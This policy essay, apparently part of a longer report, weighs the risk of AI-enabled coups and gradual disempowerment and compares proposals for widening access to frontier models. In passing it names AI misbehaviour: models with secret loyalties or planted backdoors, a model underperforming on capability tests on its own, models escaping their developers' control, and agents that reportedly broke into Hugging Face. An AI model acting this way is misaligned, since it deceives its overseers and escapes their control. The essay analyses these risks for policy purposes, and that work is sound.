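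Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil or minerals often become less accountable to citizens. The comparison suggests a real danger but not an inevitable one. Norway was already a strong democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. There is also little sign yet of AI replacing most workers, judging by Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives.

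Damage to public understanding is another slow route to unchecked power. In a scenario Hadshar invented, a council of officials and AI executives runs America's AI development and uses its models both to draft policies and to judge them. When the president proposes blocking a merger between two AI companies, the models predict economic collapse, and the proposal is dropped. Citizens have weaker models, often from the same companies, which describe the merger as good for the country. The council can keep its power without cancelling an election because the people who could object don't see what is happening.

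In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot barely changed people's views, which is somewhat reassuring. But they tested one chatbot on one issue, and people still had other sources of information. In Hadshar's scenario, nearly all of those sources depend on a few companies.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a future in which nobody seizes power. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do, and governments do the same to keep up with other countries. Each decision may be sensible. But economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and as that need disappears, voting and consumer choice may have less and less effect. Giving everyone the same AI would not necessarily help, because the pressure to replace people would remain.

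Retired people are a partial counterexample. Most no longer work, yet they have a great deal of influence in democracies because they vote. But they live in societies that still need other people's work, as every democracy so far has.

### Putting a number on the risk

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10%, but called the figure "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives the period for his 10% estimate as the next 30 years, which is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.35% a year.

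Davidson told AXRP that some of the necessary steps were fairly likely. A few companies would probably develop superintelligent AI, and their leaders would probably use it to increase their own influence somewhat. He was less sure that anyone would go as far as a secret loyalty before society had put checks in place, or that the plan would work technically. As an illustration he gave two doubtful steps a 40% chance each:

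0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

The remaining steps would bring this down to about 10% if their combined chance were roughly 60%, though Davidson did not give a figure for them. The result depends heavily on the guesses. If the two doubtful steps had a 20% chance each, their combined chance would be 4% before counting the remaining steps. Davidson also wondered whether his estimate was too low, because either a company or a president might attempt a coup. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 19% chance that at least one succeeds.

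His estimate covers all AI-enabled coups, including those that rely on loyal military robots, so the risk from exclusive access alone must be lower. Past coups are little guide to the risk, because coups in mature democracies are rare and none has involved advanced AI. The estimate is best read as one researcher's judgement that the risk is too large to ignore.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, according to Wilbin's summary of an interview. This is much higher than Davidson's figure, but the two measure different things. Duvenaud means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which could happen without a coup or exclusive access, so the gap does not show how much they disagree about coups.

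Sceptics mainly argue that many things would have to go wrong before anyone gained unchecked power. A project would have to gain a large lead and keep it long enough, and its leaders would have to be willing to use it illegally. They would then have to overcome soldiers, officials and rivals with strong reasons to resist. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI progress might not speed up sharply, that trailing projects might catch up and that competition might keep strong models widely available. The main reply is that fast progress could remove several of these obstacles at once, by producing the lead, replacing the staff who might object and leaving legislators too little time to react.

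### Which checks could weaken first

A small firm that pays more for AI than its larger rival suffers from unequal access, but both firms remain subject to the law. This kind of unequal access could still lead towards exclusive access by weakening some of the checks on whoever has the best models.

| Check | How unequal access could weaken it | What else would have to happen for it to fail |
|---|---|---|
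| Rival developers | High costs or selective government approval drive them out | Foreign and open-weight developers also fall far behind |
| Developers' staff | Fewer employees use or understand the best models | Those who remain keep quiet |
| Outside testers | Developers show them only selected models | No employee or rival exposes what they missed |
| Legislators and voters | They don't know what internal models can do | They find out too late to act |
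| Courts | Judges depend on the developer to explain its system | Officials refuse to enforce their rulings |
| Armed forces | Generals rely on one developer's AI for advice | Enough weapons obey the group, or soldiers wrongly think it has won |

Unequal access would probably reduce people's knowledge before it reduced their power to act. A legislature that cannot find out what an internal model does can still pass a law against misusing it, and soldiers can still refuse an illegal order, but they may not realise in time that they need to. Secrecy about internal models is therefore a more immediate concern than robot armies, and it already affects the legislators and testers who depend on developers for information.

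Having several suppliers or security forces guards against unchecked power only if they are independent of each other. Rulers have long divided armed force between separate bodies to make a coup harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control over AI works only if no single coalition can disable every way of recovering control. For example, an army that buys AI from two developers has little protection if one company hosts both systems in its data centres and can switch them off.

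## Proposals to widen access and the risks they carry

Most checks on a leading developer depend on outsiders having a strong model of their own, or at least knowing what the developer's model can do. Five proposals would help outsiders get one or both, but each would also make dangerous abilities available to more people. Another view is that nobody should build models so powerful that access to them is disputed.

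### Release before reuse

AI companies already use their models to help build better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for federal legislation, including a speed limit on this process. According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a developer that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

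A waiting period alone would not give anyone else access. Two days after Amodei's essay, Patel proposed adding a requirement that the model be publicly available for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January and needs 90 days to build safeguards. Under a 90-day version of Amodei's rule, its researchers could start using the model on 1 April to build the next one. Under Patel's rule, the company could release the model on 1 April but could not use it for that work until 30 June. Between those dates, competitors could buy it, voters could see roughly what the developer's own researchers would soon be using, and independent testers would have about 64 working days with it, far more than AISI has sometimes had.

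Patel would let companies take the time they need to make a model safe. The public version could also refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to speed up their own research. Under Patel's proposal, for example, Anthropic could have used Mythos 5 for its research as long as Fable 5, the filtered version, was also on sale.

Some people at the leading companies think their best models are already too dangerous to release. Patel answers that a company should then certainly not let those models build their successors, because if its monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch it planting a backdoor in the next model. The argument is convincing about monitors but less so about refusals. A public model's refusals have to hold up against millions of strangers, some of whom want to do harm, while a company can choose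 which employees use its internal model. A model could therefore be safe enough for a few hundred vetted researchers and still too dangerous to release to the public.

AdamYedidia, who supports the amendment, doubts that 90 days without incident would show that a model can safely build its successor. If the public version refuses to do AI research, the public never tests the model on the work that matters most.

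The rule would need a strict definition of public release, because a developer could otherwise comply by releasing a model at a very high price or with a tiny usage limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that the incentives "would be too perverse". The 90 days start at release, so a company in a hurry has an incentive to cut its safety work short. The rule also covers only AI research, so a company could still keep an unreleased model for lobbying or code-breaking, the uses that worry people who write about coups.

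Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, as in Amodei's version, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, if it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. They are also on the high side, because Amodei's rule covers only "significantly greater capabilities", and a developer might avoid it with a series of small upgrades.

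Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. He assumes six more generations of Claude for the sake of argument, and the waits would then total only 84 days. Lifland is more favourable, estimating a delay of two to four weeks if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout. Lifland expects less from the other step Anthropic announced, a six-week delay to the start of a training run, which Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland uses a model to estimate that this put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime.

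### Open weights

Governments can encourage developers to publish weights by paying for open models, as Switzerland did with Apertus, or by regulating those models more lightly. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

In an essay, Chatham House argues that decentralising power over AI should be a policy goal in its own right, comparable to antitrust. It warns that licensing developers could leave the technology with a few large firms, and that requests for such rules often come from those firms. One of its examples of what people do with open tools is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that uses them to build AI that helps preserve its language.

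Open weights limit what closed developers can charge and give testers and users a copy that nobody can take away. But companies can stop releasing new open models. Mistral, a French developer, started with open models in 2023 but kept its most advanced model closed less than a year later.

The greatest risk is that nobody can recall published weights, so a mistake about how dangerous a model is becomes permanent.

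What matters is the difference the model makes:

added risk = harm people could do with the new weights − harm they could do without them

Once an open-weight model with a given level of hacking skill has been released, a second one at the same level adds little risk. The first release at each level therefore matters most, and a single company can decide on it for the whole world. An American ban on open weights would not have stopped the Chinese company Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro.

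Delaying a model's publication can reduce the risk in cybersecurity, because it gives defenders time to fix flaws. It does much less for biology, since nobody can send out an update that protects people from a new virus. Developers could leave material on dangerous pathogens out of the training data, though a determined expert might train it back in. In 2024 the Chatham House essay called most fears about AI "uncertain, extrapolated and exaggerated", which was reasonable for the models of the time but is no longer true of hacking. A sensible policy would leave most open models alone and require outside tests for dangerous abilities before anyone publishes the first model at a new level of capability.

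### Supply on equal terms

Electricity companies usually have to serve everyone in their area who pays the published rate. A similar duty could require an AI developer to offer rivals the same models its own products use, on the same day and at the same price. The purpose would be to prevent foreclosure, as in the Windsurf case.

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues for non-discriminatory access to data, computing power and models. Originally a speech for the tenth anniversary of the EU's open-internet rules, it argues that today's large technology companies grew up on open networks and then closed off their own systems. It cites a finding that closed models get about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, which closely matches Menlo's later estimates. When OpenAI changed how customers' software reached GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly modifications.

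Brookings attributes the dominance of closed models to switching costs, but Ramp's figures suggest that businesses are not firmly tied to one supplier. A full duty to supply therefore seems excessive while several developers sell similar models. A duty to give notice, say 90 days before cutting off a customer or withdrawing a model, would place little burden on developers and would have given Windsurf time to adjust.

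A duty to supply all customers equally also conflicts with safety. An electricity company does not ask what its customers plan to do with the power, but the developer of a model that can find software flaws has to. The law would need to let the developer refuse customers on safety grounds so that it did not have to serve criminals, but the developer could then use safety as an excuse to refuse a competitor.

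European banking law deals with a similar conflict. Banks must offer a basic account to anyone legally resident in the EU, but must refuse if opening it would break anti-money-laundering rules. A similar law could require AI developers to accept every customer who passes the same published checks, and to name the rule that a rejected customer failed. A regulator could review the decision. Anthropic's stated reasons for cutting off Windsurf would not have counted as safety grounds.

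Computing power is also scarce. If a developer can serve only half the demand, equal terms mean that everybody waits or gets less. Equal prices would not give a small firm a large firm's budget. Competitors could also use their guaranteed access to distil the model, unless the law let developers forbid it.

An equal-supply duty could even widen the gap between internal and public models. It would apply only to models that a developer sells, so a company that didn't want to help its rivals could keep its best model in-house and sell finished products instead. The duty would work better alongside a rule like Patel's, which gives developers a reason to release their models.

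### Staged release under published rules

Giving some users a dangerous model first can be right, but in 2026 the people left out did not know what they had to do to get in, how long they would wait or whom they could ask to reconsider. A law on staged release could settle four things:

1. which test results justify holding a model back
2. what an organisation must show to get it early
3. when the restriction ends unless someone gives public reasons to extend it
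4. who hears appeals, and how quickly.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which need a safety certificate before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, models above a certain amount of training compute would go through outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only because of those risks, and the law would have to guard against favouritism. Such a law might have prevented the June letter about Fable 5, or at least made officials say which test the model had failed. But it would not tell a developer which organisations should get access before everyone else.

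The criteria for early access should cover need as well as size, so that a rural hospital can qualify. A developer could reserve some places for small organisations and independent testers, and choose among qualified applicants by lottery.

A restriction should last only as long as it can still achieve something, so it should end when defenders have had time to make their fixes or when an equally capable model is freely available, whichever comes first. Appeals also have to be fast. The controls on Fable 5 ended within weeks, so a court that took a year to rule would have been useless. A small panel with security clearances could decide urgent cases within a week.

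Lifland supports giving the government power to block models but expects its decisions to remain contested, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. Clear thresholds also encourage cheating. A developer could tune a model to score just below the limit, or the model might underperform on the test without the developer's direction. Officials could keep renewing a restriction, though having to publish their reasons each time would make that harder.

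Misuse becomes more likely as developers approve more users. If, for illustration, each organisation had an independent 0.5% chance a year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. A developer that runs the model as a service can cut off an attacker once it notices. Staged release is still much safer than publishing the weights, because the developer can expand access gradually and withdraw it.

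### Several independent holders

The first four proposals mostly help customers, researchers and the public. Forethought recommends a narrower measure to prevent coups. Developers would share their strongest capabilities with several independent stakeholders, so that no small group has sole access to them. Courts, legislatures, opposition parties and allied governments are obvious candidates. A legislature could use a strong model to look for loopholes in a bill that an AI company had helped to draft. An opposition party could check a president's legal claims with the same model that the president's lawyers used.

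Forethought also wants developers to disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and to secure their systems even against their own senior executives. It recommends that armies buy AI from more than one supplier and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup.

A simple calculation shows both the benefit and the cost of adding holders. If each holder has a chance q of falling under the control of the same group and a chance p of leaking or misusing the model, then with k independent holders:

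chance that the group controls all of them = qᵏ

chance of at least one leak or misuse = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Holders | Chance that one group controls all (q = 30%) | Chance of a leak or misuse (p = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 9.6% |

The percentages are invented to illustrate a real pattern. The second and third holders add most of the protection, while each further holder adds nearly as much risk as the one before. A few holders are therefore better than one or a hundred.

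The calculation fails if the holders depend on each other, for instance because they all use the developer's service. At least one holder would need a separate copy of the model on computers the developer does not control, which again creates a risk that the weights will be stolen. If the model has a secret loyalty, sharing it gives every holder the same compromised advice. The holders would need their own testers, which few courts or parliaments have.

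One difficulty with giving opposition parties access is deciding which parties qualify. A fixed rule, such as including every party with at least 5% of the seats, would leave less room for favouritism than a decision by the government. The parties' use should also be limited, because a party that can use a model to look for security flaws could use it to break into a rival's email. Parties might therefore get the model's help with law and policy but not with hacking.

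A leader who wanted unchecked power could try to cancel the arrangement. Forethought accepts this, but argues that no single person could remove some of the protections, and that leaders may not think of seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. It adds that powerful people have a reason to agree to such protections now, while none of them knows who would be on the losing side. That reason weakens once one of them has a clear lead.

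### What the law requires

No federal law in the United States gives businesses, voters or researchers a right to use a frontier model. The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that the sponsors drew the bill from a broader package, the Great American AI Act.

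According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would include Grok 4 but not GPT-4 or Apertus. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework covering catastrophic risks, release decisions and the security of their model weights. They would also have to report safety incidents, and state attorneys general could request the reports. The very largest developers would have to hire outside verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, for ongoing checks.

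The bill would make some outside testing, now voluntary for developers, a legal duty. The public would also learn how a developer decides whether to release a model, but that would not in itself give anyone access. The bill predates Amodei's waiting period and Patel's amendment.

The FRONTIER Act has progressed slowly. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in late August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January, the sponsors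 will have to reintroduce it.

Proposals also differ on whether federal law should replace stricter state laws. The sponsors of a bipartisan House bill want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. The dispute matters because some state laws already go further than federal law. Illinois, for example, requires yearly outside audits.

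The EU has the strongest access duty in force, but developers owe it only to the regulator, the AI Office, which can appoint independent experts to test a model. Developers must also give documentation to companies that build products on their models. This helps those companies use a model, but the rule doesn't require anyone to sell it to them.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to giving outside testers a right of access. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to some models, to publish criteria for choosing them, and not to retaliate against testers who follow the rules. Signing is voluntary, though, and the access covers only models already on the market.

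### Building nothing that needs sharing

Every proposal so far accepts that companies will keep building stronger models. Some people think this is a mistake, because not building a sufficiently dangerous model would avoid three problems. Restricting access to a few people or companies risks a loss of checks on their power, widening access risks misuse, and a model that might escape its developers' control is dangerous whoever has it.

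*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wants developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. He puts the chance of disaster at 50% if they press ahead as fast as they can, and sees a one-in-three chance that an AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Lifland also wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an agreement with China. Under Lifland's proposal, if that attempt failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

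Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. But Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested a "global coordination mechanism", loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties, to slow or even halt development. The company said all the leading developers would have to take part.

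The effect of a pause on access would depend on what stopped. If companies stopped training new models but kept releasing the ones they had, the public would get the internal models within months. If they stopped releasing as well, the people who have those models today would remain the only ones with access. A pause would also need enforcement, since anyone who continued in secret could gain the exclusive access that the pause was meant to prevent. Inspectors would have to see inside companies and data centres, so even people who want to stop building frontier AI need much of the outside access that other reformers are asking for.

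### The proposals compared

The table's entries are judgements based on the arguments above, since nobody has tried any of these measures in full on frontier models.

| Proposal | Competition | Participation | Testing | Misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before reuse | Rivals can buy a model before it helps build the next one | Voters see much more of what developers can do | At least 90 days of open testing, mostly of answers | Medium to high, depending on the filters and on whether companies rush |
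| Open weights | Limits prices, but several months behind the frontier | Groups can keep and adapt their own copy | Full access to open models, none to closed ones | High and permanent for the first model at a dangerous new level |
| Equal supply | Strong protection from foreclosure, but may keep the best models in-house | Little effect | Little effect | Low with strict screening, high without it |
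| Staged release under published rules | Shorter and fairer head starts | People know why they are waiting and for how long | Good if testers have reserved places | Low to medium, rising with the number of users |
| Several independent holders | Almost no effect on ordinary firms | Helps courts, legislatures and opposition parties keep their power to object | Good if the holders have expert staff | Medium, rising with each holder |
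| A pause | Lets rivals catch up if releases continue | More time for public debate | More time, and inspectors to enforce it | Low for new abilities, unchanged for existing ones |
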